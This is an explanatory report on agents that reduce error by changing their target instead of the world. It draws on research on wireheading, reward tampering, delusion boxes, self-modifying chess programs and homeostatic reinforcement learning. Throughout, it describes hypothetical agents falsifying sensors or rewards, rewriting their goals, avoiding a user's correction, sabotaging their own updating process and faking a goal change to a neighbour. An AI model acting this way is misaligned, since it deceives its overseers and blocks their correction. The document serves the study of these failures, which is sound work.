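# Lowering one's own set-point instead of changing the world

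## Two ways to remove an error: change the world or change the target

A regulating agent is anything that measures some quantity, compares the measurement with a target and acts to bring the two closer. A thermostat is the usual example, but a student who wants a certain grade, a company that watches its sales figures and a computer program that learns from reward are also regulating agents. Engineers call the target a set-point, and the difference between it and the quantity's present value is the error. Textbook accounts usually treat the set-point as fixed and focus on how well the agent reduces the error.

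Some agents can also change the set-point. People lower their hopes, organisations revise their standards, and a program with access to its own code could rewrite its goal. The error then falls even though nothing in the world has improved. This worries AI safety researchers, because a machine that reduces its error this way has stopped doing the job its designers gave it. Philosophers and psychologists recognise the same behaviour in people, for whom lowering a target can be either a failure or good sense.

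### Four places to act on the loop

A room is at 12 degrees, and its thermostat has a set-point of 20. A sensor measures the controlled quantity, the air temperature, and the thermostat stores the reading. The thermostat subtracts this reading from the set-point, gets an error of 8 degrees and switches on a heater. As the room warms, the readings rise and the error shrinks, and at 20 degrees the thermostat switches the heater off. Engineers call this a feedback loop because each action changes the quantity and therefore the next reading.

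The heater responds only to a difference between two stored numbers, and anything that makes the numbers equal will switch it off. A thermostat with hands and access to its own memory would have four ways of doing that:

| Action | Room | Sensor | Stored reading | Set-point | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Heat the room | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Warm the sensor | 12 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
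| Overwrite the stored reading | 12 | 12 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Set the target to 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) draws a similar map for reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In its diagrams, an action can affect the state of the world, as the designer intends, but it can also affect the agent's observations, its stored beliefs, the reward function (the rule that turns observations or beliefs into a reward) and the reward number itself. Changing the reward number also has a thermostat counterpart, which is to write a zero where the result of the subtraction goes. The set-point stays at 20, but the thermostat loses the comparison.

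Whether an edit raises the reward depends on what the reward is computed from. A cleaning robot that loses points whenever it sees dirt can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. Majha and colleagues discuss a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to compute the reward from the robot's beliefs about the room instead. Closing its eyes would not normally make the robot believe that the dirt has gone. But if the belief is stored somewhere in memory, a capable enough robot could edit that too.

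Majha and colleagues also ran simulations in which an agent searched a small grid for a reward dispenser, and one blue cell altered some part of any agent that stepped on it. In one version, the cell rewrote the agent's reward function so that every state earned the maximum. Agents with little computing power sometimes failed to use the cell, while agents that could plan far enough ahead used it consistently. This result is less surprising than it sounds because, as they admit, using the cell is almost by definition the sensible choice for an agent built to maximise reward.

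Warming the sensor and overwriting the stored reading both work by making the agent wrong about the room. If the agent instead sets its target to 12, it can be right about the room, including how cold it is for the people in it, and still have no error.

An agent that removes an error by falsifying its observations loses information that it would keep if it changed its target instead. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent and its reward function share the same observations, the agent has some reason not to tamper with them, because it needs them to plan. For example, an agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera lens will collect reward for the diamond but see less of where it is going.

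The edit is also harder to catch because the agent's beliefs stay accurate, so an inspector who checks them against the facts will find no errors. Hibbard's proposal to compute reward from accurate beliefs doesn't help either. The agent would still know that the temperature is 12 degrees, but it could count 12 degrees as success. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat the two problems separately. They recommend belief-based rewards to deal with false inputs. One of their remedies for changes to the reward function is to have the agent evaluate the future with its current function.

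### Targets with two sides and targets with one

For some targets, a miss in either direction is an error. Body temperature, for example, can be too high or too low. If x is the present value and s the set-point, this two-sided error is |x − s|. For other targets, such as a pass mark, only a shortfall counts, so the error is s − x when x is below s and zero otherwise. These targets are better called thresholds.

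With the room at 12 degrees and the target at 20, both formulas give 8, and when the agent lowers the target to 12, both give zero. They differ when somebody else warms the room to 20 with a heater. The agent with the two-sided set-point again has an error of 8, because the room is now too warm, and it will open the windows or run the cooling until the room is back at 12, putting as much effort into restoring the bad state as it once put into correcting it. The agent with the threshold has no error at 15 or 20 degrees and will act only if the room drops below 12.

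An agent that has lowered a threshold has stopped helping, but someone else can take over the work. If the agent has instead moved a two-sided set-point, it will undo whatever the new helper does.

The equipment can hide the distinction. A thermostat that controls only a heater cannot cool a room, so it behaves like a one-sided regulator whichever formula it uses. Its owner would find out which one it uses only after connecting an air conditioner. The extreme case of a one-sided goal is one that every possible state satisfies, such as the rewritten reward function in the blue-cell simulation. An agent with that goal is indifferent to everything in the world, except perhaps whether the edit stays in place.

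### Wireheading and reward tampering

The best-known term in this area comes from experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that electric current delivered to certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of James Olds (2024), he discovered this while using a hand-held button to give a rat in an open field quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. Rats were then tested in a Skinner box, a chamber with a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a plain-language account of the paper, they pressed the lever continually for only a brief pulse of current, at rates comparable to those that natural rewards produce.

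The word "wireheading" is newer. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) trace it to a science-fiction story Larry Niven published in 1969. They say writers have since stretched it to cover any change to an agent's reward system that subverts the system's purpose.

The current gave the rats a signal of success that food or some other good would ordinarily have had to produce, without moving their target. In an experiment described in *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*, rats had two levers. Both delivered the same train of pulses, but one raised the current a little for the next press and the other lowered it. By switching between levers now and then, each of the two rats in the figure kept the current within fairly narrow bounds over sessions of four and six hours. That looks like regulation around a two-sided set-point for the strength of the current, rather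 than a constant desire for more.

Reward tampering is a newer, more precise term. Everitt and colleagues define it in the 2019 paper as an agent improperly influencing the process that computes its reward. The agent may influence the reward function or the information that the function receives. Their example of a false input is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

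For the reward function they use a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and receives

reward = a × (diamonds in the area) + b × (rocks in the area).

Each of a and b is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the program initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user's cell corrects this mistake. Two other cells flip the signs of a and b whenever the agent stands on them. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will set both to +1, then gather both rocks and diamonds. The edit widens what counts as success, but the agent still has to collect the objects.

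Their definition depends on what the user assumes, for instance that the agent will not avoid correction by walking around the user's cell. Moving a target is therefore not always tampering. A thermostat may lower its target to 16 degrees at night if its owner has allowed that. A change that breaks the owner's conditions is tampering, even if the program uses an ordinary menu to make it.

Authors disagree about whether editing one's own goal is wireheading. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) calls it self-modification, and uses "wireheading" only for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward it receives from the environment. A companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), covers wireheading and gives the example of a chess program that alters its sensors to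 report the maximum reward whatever happens on the board.

Herd and colleagues draw the boundary elsewhere. They call it wireheading when an agent deliberately edits its motivations or its representations of the world to make its goals easier to attain. In their terms, setting the thermostat to 12 would be motivation hacking. Warming the sensor comes closer to "representation hacking", which they illustrate with an agent that values rabbits and decides to simulate them to avoid looking after real ones. Majha and colleagues also count both as wireheading. Even the 2019 paper on reward tampering, which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, notes that people sometimes use "wireheading" for changes to the reward function.

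This disagreement is only about a word, but it can mislead, because a proof that an agent won't change its goal doesn't establish whether it will tamper with its sensors. Everitt and colleagues point out this gap in their 2016 result.

From here on, *wireheading* means getting the signal of success by acting on the machinery that produces it. Where an argument depends on whether goal editing counts as wireheading, this report gives the author's own definition. *Reward tampering* means changing how reward is computed, by altering either the reward function or its inputs. *Moving the target* means changing the set-point so that the error falls without any change in the world.

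### The old target or the new one

Targets also change without anyone deciding to change them. Herd and colleagues call this motivation drift and give the example of a person who learns to like mushrooms. An agent that changes its target deliberately can compare the options first, but it needs a standard to compare them by.

Suppose the thermostat, set to 20 degrees in a 12-degree room, could choose between heating the room and lowering its target to 12. Heating leaves no error by the old target but makes the room 8 degrees too warm by the new one, while lowering the target leaves the room 8 degrees too cold by the old target and exactly right by the new one. The loop contains no other number for deciding which target to use in the comparison. If the target is only a minimum, both options satisfy the new one, and the price of fuel is enough to make lowering the target the better choice.

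Herd and colleagues pose the same choice for a human. Suppose someone offers you an implant that makes every moment ecstatic, pauses long enough for you to look after your body, and has none of the drawbacks of drugs. You refuse if you judge by your current goals, because you would stop caring about them and they would go unmet, but you accept if you add up future reward. Everitt and Hutter find the same split in Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment, where the machine gives its user the most pleasant delusions but leaves them unable to do anything useful in the real world. They think an agent that maximises reward would go in, while one that maximises the value of the actual state of the world would stay out.

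Judging a change by the old target seems safer, and the 2016 paper on self-modification proves a version of that claim under stated assumptions. But Herd and colleagues doubt that the old goals will always lead someone to reject the edit. People value ideas as vague as "a new source of pleasure", so they may want the implant even by their existing standards. The old target may also be wrong. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent that judges by its current reward function and foresees that the user would correct it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks.

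Neither the old target nor the new one is automatically the right standard for judging a change of target. Whenever an agent can change its own target, whether it is a chess program or a bank, we need to find out which of the two it uses to judge the change.

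## A chess program that can rewrite its own goal

In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues imagine a program that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and gets back a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. But because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces this goal with "return 1", a rule that gives every position the top score. The researchers ask which kinds of agent would type the command.

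In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues mention a real bug of roughly this kind. In some versions of Super Mario, a player can run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable enough learner might use this to maximise its score directly.

Whether the chess program types the command depends less on how clever it is than on how it adds up the future.

### Three ways of valuing an edit

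At each step in the 2016 model, the agent chooses an action with two parts, something to do in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function scores the history so far between 0 and 1. The agent keeps its goal by choosing the same function again. The world then produces a percept, which is whatever the agent observes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

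Utility functions in the model depend only on what happens in the world, so an edit does not itself raise or lower utility. The agent also believes that its edits do not affect what it will observe.

Let u be the present utility function and u′ the one that the action installs. Let π be the present policy and π′ the policy that the agent will follow after the action. The history after the action and its percept is h′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The value Q of an action is then one of these:

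- Hedonistic agent: Q = E[ u′(h′) + γ V(h′, π) ]
- Ignorant agent: Q = E[ u(h′) + γ V(h′, π) ]
- Realistic agent: Q = E[ u(h′) + γ V(h′, π′) ]

E is the average over the percepts that the agent thinks possible, and V is the value of continuing from h′ under the policy shown. The ignorant and realistic agents use the same u for every later step. The hedonistic agent switches to a new function whenever its plan includes an edit.

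The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. The ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal, but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever goal it installs. The realistic agent also uses its present goal, but predicts what the altered program would do. "Ignorant" describes the agent's value function, not necessarily its knowledge. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could know how its own code works and still use a value function that leaves this out.

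### The three agents in a cold room

Take the room at 12 degrees with a target of 20. Suppose the heater warms it by 2 degrees a step, fuel costs 1 a step, and the room then keeps its temperature. The discount factor is 0.9 and the agent counts the error after each step. It wants the lowest total cost. (Costs become utilities between 0 and 1 if we subtract them from a constant and rescale, which doesn't change any comparison.)

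Heating takes four steps. The errors after them are 6, 4, 2 and 0, and with fuel the costs are 7, 5, 3 and 1:

7 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.729 × 1 = 14.66

The alternative is to set the target to 12 and do nothing. The total penalty is then 0 under the new target, but 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80 under the old one, because the room is 8 degrees too cold at every step forever.

The hedonistic agent compares 14.66 with 0 and edits its target. The realistic agent compares 14.66 with 80 and turns on the heater.

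The ignorant agent can go wrong even while it is heating. It may consider running the heater for one step and setting its target to 12 in the same action. Because it forecasts that it will keep heating afterwards, it expects a total penalty of 14.66, the same as for heating without the edit. It therefore has no reason to prefer either action and may pick the edit by accident. The room would then reach 14 degrees, and the altered program, which has no cooler, would switch off the heater and leave the room at that temperature. Under the old target, the penalty is 7 for the first step and 6 for every step after it, or 61 in all.

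Fuel can also be too expensive. Each step of heating removes 2 degrees of error from that step and every later one, which is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. If fuel costs more than 20 a step, the realistic agent leaves the room cold. It still gains nothing by lowering its target, because it judges the change by its current target, which gives a cold room a penalty of 80 whether or not the agent keeps that target. And if fuel might become cheaper, keeping the target leaves the agent ready to heat the room. A person might lower the target just to stop feeling disappointed, and that could perhaps be reasonable, but this calculation doesn't include disappointment.

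### Why the results hold outside the room

Theorem 14 in the 2016 paper covers hedonistic agents. No step can score more than 1, so no policy can have a value above 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1 / (1 − γ), or 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. A policy that keeps choosing "return 1" reaches this maximum whatever it does on the chessboard, so typing the command is always among a hedonistic agent's best options. Everitt and colleagues add that the result still holds if the agent foresees how the edit will change its play. This is because the agent will score its future bad moves by the edited rule, which gives them the maximum score.

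After the edit, the program still scores the future by the goals it will have then, so it has a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old goal. Everitt and colleagues describe a worst case in which the program's only goal is to survive and keep receiving its scores, and they compare such an agent to a computer virus. The program might instead be indifferent to being switched off. They leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

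For ignorant agents, Theorem 15 concerns two policies that are identical except for one edit. The agent predicts its later actions from its present policy, and neither its beliefs nor its utility function depends on edits. It therefore predicts the same future for both policies and values them equally. This indifference extends to any edit, including harmful ones. One of the paper's examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer. An agent with an ignorant value function ignores how the damage would affect its later decisions.

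By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original goal. Suppose the chess program is choosing a successor, and one candidate would play badly after a particular reply from the opponent. The program could make the same move now and keep its original policy instead. That option does at least as well after every reply and better after this one. The model gives every percept a probability above zero, so the bad successor has a lower expected value, and a program that chooses optimally won't pick it. The same reasoning then applies to the successor it does pick, and to each one after that.

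Everitt and colleagues admit that part of this is nearly a tautology, since they define the realistic value function as expected success by the original goal. The theorem also allows harmless edits. A chess program may rewrite itself to run faster, and a thermostat with no cooler could change its target from exactly 20 degrees to at least 20 without changing its behavior. This is one reason Everitt and colleagues prefer not to penalize all self-modification in the utility function, which could block useful changes along with dangerous ones.

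### What earlier authors had argued

The idea that an agent would protect its own goal predates these theorems. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a "Gödel machine", a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) reports Schmidhuber's conclusion that such a machine would rewrite its goal only if it could first prove that the change was useful according to its existing goal.

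Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, without mathematics, that almost any intelligent system would try to preserve its goal, because a goal is more likely to be met if the system's future versions still pursue it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrate this with a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. It hasn't switched yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and will probably keep its current goal.

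Hibbard turned the argument into a proof in his Proposition 4. He supposed that, after some history, another policy was strictly better than the agent's own. Both policies get the same score for what has already happened, so the advantage must come from their next choices, after at least one possible observation. But the agent's own policy, by definition, makes the best available choice there, including the choice of what to become next, so no such advantage can exist.

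The proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. It also assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so it keeps its existing program when an alternative is equally good. Hibbard thinks this is reasonable because an edit that brings no gain isn't worth the trouble.

The 2016 paper removes the tie-breaking rule. Hibbard shows that at least one optimal policy leaves itself alone, while Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless edits, however it breaks ties. The difference matters because, as they observe, Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees a tie between editing and not editing, so a rule that favours the existing program would keep it from changing. Without the rule, it could damage itself to any extent, while the realistic agent would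 still be safe. The paper also narrows Omohundro's claim by showing that an intelligent agent will preserve its goal only if it foresees what an edit will do and judges the result by the goal it has now.

### An agent can keep its goal and falsify its inputs

The chess program's original goal is to collect the reward that the interface reports. It could keep this goal and alter the chessboard program so that it reports a reward of 1 after every move. This would fully achieve the original goal, and Theorem 16 does not rule it out.

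The room example has the same gap. If the target applies to the stored reading, and overwriting that reading with 20 carries no penalty, then under the old target tampering has a penalty of 0 and heating has a penalty of 14.66, so a realistic agent would tamper.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this option with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent gives the box a small program, and the box runs it on the incoming observation and passes on the result. At first the box passes everything on unchanged.

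They argue that a reward-seeking agent will use the box to feed itself a constant reward of 1. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r its average reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent will switch to the box once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r). If it normally earns 0.5, it will switch once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. A higher r raises this threshold, but exploration can raise P as high as necessary.

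An agent that seeks to satisfy a goal defined on its observations will use the box too, and so will one that seeks to predict its next observation, since it can send itself a sequence that is easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge won't use the box all the time, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau give arguments for these claims, not full proofs. They also note that a Gödel machine would be no safer, and that if the environment can alter the agent's code, a reward-seeker with a delusion box may come to behave like an agent whose only purpose is to keep its code intact. Everitt and colleagues fear much the same outcome for the hedonistic chess program, but the reward-seeker could reach it without editing its goal.

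Hibbard answers the delusion box by proposing to compute reward from the agent's beliefs. In his version, which he calls model-based utility, these beliefs are a model of the environment that the agent learns from its actions and observations. He uses his own dogs as an example. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges from this belief whether they are well. A delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were would not serve his aim.

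He tests the idea in two toy worlds. One has three hidden yes-or-no variables that mostly run through a cycle of seven states, with a 1 percent chance at each step that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent observes two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it guesses the third correctly. It can also overwrite its own observations. The random errors mean it has to keep watching to guess well. Its model predicts that overwriting its observations would make its guesses worse, so it leaves them alone. In the other world, the agent predicts a variable it can see. It scores 0.875 on average if it watches and 0.5 if it blinds itself.

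These are only two worlds, and Hibbard says he has no proof for a broad class of agents. The protection also depends on the world being somewhat unpredictable. In a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would not need to observe anything more, so its utility function would give it no reason to avoid the box. Another difficulty is practical: the designers have to describe what they want before the agent has built its model, and the description must then match something in that model.

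Hibbard proved Proposition 4 because he worried that an agent with model-based utility might still delude itself by rewriting its utility function. A thermostat with both protections has a target for its estimate of the room's actual temperature, and it evaluates any edit against that target. Overwriting the reading and lowering the set-point then each carry a penalty of 80.

### Agents that choose almost optimally

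Even for edits to the goal, Theorem 16 covers only the path the agent actually takes. A thermostat could pick a successor that would behave absurdly after opening a window in winter, as long as the successor never opens one. This is harmless in the model, but it might matter in a real building, where a fault could open the window.

A bigger assumption is that the agent always chooses the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak study agents that may fall slightly short of the best achievable value, and prove that the ability to self-modify can make this shortfall grow exponentially with time.

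The cause is discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the first step. If the agent tolerates losses of up to ε at the start, it may accept any later loss up to ε / γ^(t−1). This limit rises with t until it reaches 1 / (1 − γ), the largest possible loss.

Suppose the thermostat heats the room as usual but plans an edit that will leave it at 12 degrees from step 43 onwards. At that step, the remaining penalty under the old target will be 80. Discounted to the first step, that penalty is 80 × 0.9⁴², or about 0.96. A thermostat with a tolerance of 1 could therefore accept the plan, even though it would never make the same edit immediately.

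How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care less about later steps, the loss measured from the start is at most ε. But if they added the discount only to keep the computation manageable, they could end up with a machine that works well for a while and then abandons its goal. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster.

Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and don't claim that every imperfect agent will behave this way. Their model also leaves out any human who could step in and correct the agent. Other kinds of imperfection are less dangerous. An agent may have a slightly wrong utility function, inaccurate beliefs or too steep a discount rate, but if it optimises perfectly, self-modification doesn't make its losses worse, because it won't choose a successor that it judges to be worse.

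They also object that Theorem 16 holds only "almost surely", so it could fail on percept sequences that have probability zero. This objection seems minor because both papers assume that the agent gives every percept a positive probability, which means no finite sequence has probability zero.

### When a realistic agent would still edit its goal

Even a perfect optimiser may have good reasons to change its goal. Miller and colleagues list three conditions that they think will account for most cases. The agent expects that changing its utility function will lead to better results by the old one, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

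The basic example is a promise. Alice can be nice or mean to a machine, which offers her a reward for being nice. Once she has been nice, giving her the reward no longer benefits the machine. Alice foresees this, so she is mean. If the machine could visibly rewrite its goal so that breaking its promise scored worse than keeping it, she would believe the promise and both would gain. Threats work the same way, and Omohundro had already suggested that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goal and let its opponents see the change.

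An agent that meets the same partners repeatedly could rely on its reputation instead. Miller and colleagues doubt that this will always be enough. An agent that can rewrite itself to regain trust has less to lose by cheating, and its partners will know that.

Suppose a neighbour controls the boiler and supplies heat only to thermostats whose real target is 18 degrees or lower, which the neighbour can check. If the thermostat keeps its target of 20, it gets no heat, and the penalty is 80. If it changes its target to 18, it heats for three steps, with a discounted penalty of 13.93, and then stays 2 degrees below the old target forever, which adds 14.58. The total penalty, measured by the old target, is 28.51. A realistic thermostat should therefore accept the lower target, although the penalty would be smaller if it could fake the change and keep aiming for 20.

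This doesn't contradict Theorem 16. The theorem assumes that the agent's edits have no effect on what it later observes, and Hibbard's proof assumes that the environment cannot read the program. A neighbour who inspects the set-point breaks both assumptions.

How often such cases arise will depend on how strong the agent is compared with others. An agent much stronger than everyone else has little reason to change its goal as part of a bargain. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent among many equally strong rivals might trade away almost all of its original goal to survive. This is speculation about machines that don't exist. They also report two other reasons Omohundro allowed for an agent to rewrite its utility function. The agent may have a preference about the function's form, or it may want to save the memory needed to store it.

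None of these reasons would lead a program whose goal is to win at chess to adopt "return 1". Miller and colleagues think that if a machine maximises its own score counter instead of doing its task, it was pursuing the number in the counter all along and we were wrong about its goal. The same reading fits the hedonistic chess program, whose one stable aim is to have high scores later, by whatever rule it then uses. Winning games was only one way to get them.

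### The same idea in reinforcement learning

The settings of a reinforcement learner's reward function can change while the learner is at work, for example when designers train the function further on human feedback. Let R(S, θ) be the reward for state S under settings θ. A standard learner at step 1 tries to maximise

R(S₁, θ₁) + R(S₂, θ₂) + R(S₃, θ₃) + …

A hedonistic agent scores each future state by the settings it will have at that time, then adds up the scores. If it can change the settings, it can raise the total without improving any of the states.

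The remedy in the paper on reward tampering, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function), keeps the first settings throughout:

R(S₁, θ₁) + R(S₂, θ₁) + R(S₃, θ₁) + …

One of their hypothetical cases is an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own, with a reward function that always returns the maximum. The fake update is the best possible outcome for the agent under the first sum, but brings no gain under the second. They trace the idea to Schmidhuber, to Orseau and Ring, to Daniel Dewey and to the 2016 paper.

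This method requires the planner to have today's reward function, or a good model of it, to score imagined futures. A learner that knows only its past rewards can predict the rewards it will receive, but it can't score a future with today's function. For that learner, the reward function is part of the outside world, like the chessboard program, and altering it works like using the delusion box.

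Realistic planning also gives an agent a reason to resist correction, like the rock collector that avoids its user. Everitt and colleagues list two more problems in the 2016 paper. If the designers intended the goal to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent may prefer to keep its current goal and stop learning. And an agent that sometimes tries random actions to explore may remove this habit, because exploring usually lowers its expected score. An ignorant agent would resist none of these changes, but only because it overlooks how they would affect its behaviour, and it might wreck itself for the same reason.

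### Do trained agents aim at reward?

So far the agent has planned by a goal written down somewhere. Engineers instead train many systems by rewarding a neural network for good behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that it behaves that way more often. Everitt and colleagues restrict their analysis of tampering to the objective that the designers train for, and set aside what a trained network might itself come to pursue. Researchers disagree about whether such a network would pursue the reward.

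Alex Turner thinks that in general it would not. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". He objects to treating reward as a statement of how good each outcome is, and thinks its main effect is mechanical. If a robot is rewarded for picking up trash, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise the trash and go after it. The robot may then care about trash rather than reward. A chess program trained this way might similarly come to care about checkmates, and "return 1" would not help it get any.

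In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes reaches a related conclusion about agents that do plan ahead. He divides such an agent into a planner with desires and a simple updating process, which he calls a demon. When an outcome brings more or less reward than the planner's desires implied, the demon adjusts those desires using crude rules. It may, for instance, credit whatever the planner was thinking about at the time.

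The planner could come to desire the reward signal itself, but only if the signal gets some of this credit, and Byrnes gives reasons why it might get little. A child learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward. Years later, the same person learns that certain brain signals predict it equally well. By then the reward is no longer a surprise, so there is no prediction error to correct, and the thought of the signals never becomes attractive. Timing may also matter, because if credit goes mainly to events just before the surprise, the reward signal arrives too late to receive much.

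Byrnes therefore expects a weak wireheading drive, in which the agent wants more reward if other things are equal, rather than a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He also expects the planner to try to sabotage the demon by default, since the demon could change what the planner wants. The realistic agent also resists being edited, but here the agent protects the desires it has learned rather than the ones its designers intended. It need not resist every change. Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children.

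*when is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion of Turner's thesis, contains a reply based on meta-learning, which means learning how to learn. If the same behaviour earns reward every time, training can build that behaviour in, and the agent never needs to think about reward. If the task keeps switching during training, however, a fixed habit will keep failing, and a large enough network could learn to track what is currently being rewarded. On this view, Turner's claim may describe what happens in most set-ups rather than what must happen in all of them.

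An agent that plans by maximising a reward function is another difficult case for Turner, because it is built to target reward. Turner and Byrnes disagree less than their titles suggest. Turner denies that reward will be an agent's primary value, and Byrnes allows that an agent may have a weak desire for it. Much of their remaining disagreement is about which training conditions would strengthen that desire.

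The danger the chess program's designers face depends on what the program has come to care about. If it cares about checkmates and judges edits realistically, it will leave the command alone. If it cares about reward and judges edits realistically, it will keep that goal, but it will still falsify its rewards when it can. A program that cares only about chess may not stay that way, either. Suppose that during training it accidentally types a command that sets its reward to 1. The update will strengthen whatever led it to type the command, and the program may begin to want to type it again.

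## Learning agents with a button that relieves their needs

The chess program received its reward from outside, through an interface. But an animal's rewards depend on the state of its own body, so a hungry rat gets a lot of reward from food and a full one gets very little. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turns this idea into a formula that a learning program can use. The formula limits how much reward the program can earn, and some AI safety researchers hope such a limit would leave an agent with little reason to cheat.

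### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin describe a body by a list of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, written h₁, h₂ and so on. Each has a set-point, h₁*, h₂* and so on. A single number, the drive, measures how far the body is from all its set-points together:

D = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

The exponents n and m are free choices. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the ideal state. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

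reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose hunger is the only need, n is 4 and m is 2, so that the drive is the square of the deficit. A bite that cuts the deficit from 4 to 3 gives a reward of 16 − 9 = 7. The same bite gives a reward of 1 when the deficit is 1, and −1 when there is no deficit, because it makes the animal too full. When n is larger than m and both are above 1, a strong need also lowers the value of satisfying a different one, as in Keramati and Gutkin's example that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach.

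Because each reward is a difference between two drives, the rewards over a whole episode collapse into something very simple:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

When the relief from each step is added up, every drive between the first and the last cancels, so the total is the first drive minus the last. The drive can't fall below zero, so total relief can't exceed D₀, the drive at the start. In the 12-degree room with a target of 20, four steps of heating earn 2 each, or 8 in all. The thermostat would gain nothing by opening a window, letting the room cool by 2 degrees and heating it again, because it would lose 2 and then earn 2.

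If late rewards count as much as early ones, an animal that goes straight to its set-point earns no more than one that nearly starves on the way. Keramati and Gutkin use discounting to remove this tie. With a discount factor γ below 1, they show that the total reward for a path that ends at the set-point is

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of the drives along the way)

The path with the most reward therefore also has the smallest discounted deviations. With γ at 0.9, heating the room at once earns 6.88, while heating it one step later earns 6.19.

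### The hope behind bounded goals

Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö are among those who favour bounded, homeostatic goals for AI. As Metoyer (2026) explains in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the idea is that these goals are safer to optimise because they give an agent less reason to take extreme actions.

A machine that maximizes paperclips always has a reason to make another one, but a machine with a target of 100 has no reason to make a 101st, which it would count as an error. If the machine has several needs and its drive squares each deviation from a set-point, reducing the largest deviation is usually the most rewarding, so it won't pursue one need while the others get steadily worse. It can rest once all its needs are close to their set-points.

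A target of exactly 100 could still lead to extremes, because the machine might put endless effort into guarding and recounting its paperclips. Supporters of the approach can reply that guarding has downsides too, and that an agent with other needs would soon gain more by meeting those needs.

By the same reasoning, a bounded reward should be safe from tampering. An agent shouldn't abandon its job to game a signal if it can gain only a fixed amount that way and more by doing the job. Metoyer tested this prediction.

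### Three needs and a reset button

The experiments used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. It sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid. The agent gets a reward between 0.1 and 1 for solving the puzzle, with more for a faster solution, and nothing for failing.

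Metoyer added three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step, with a set-point of zero. In DoorKey, seeing a view for the first time in an episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking something up sets the need to grasp to zero, and opening or closing the door sets the need to open to zero. The drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. These needs work as hints because the agent relieves them by doing things the puzzle requires anyway.

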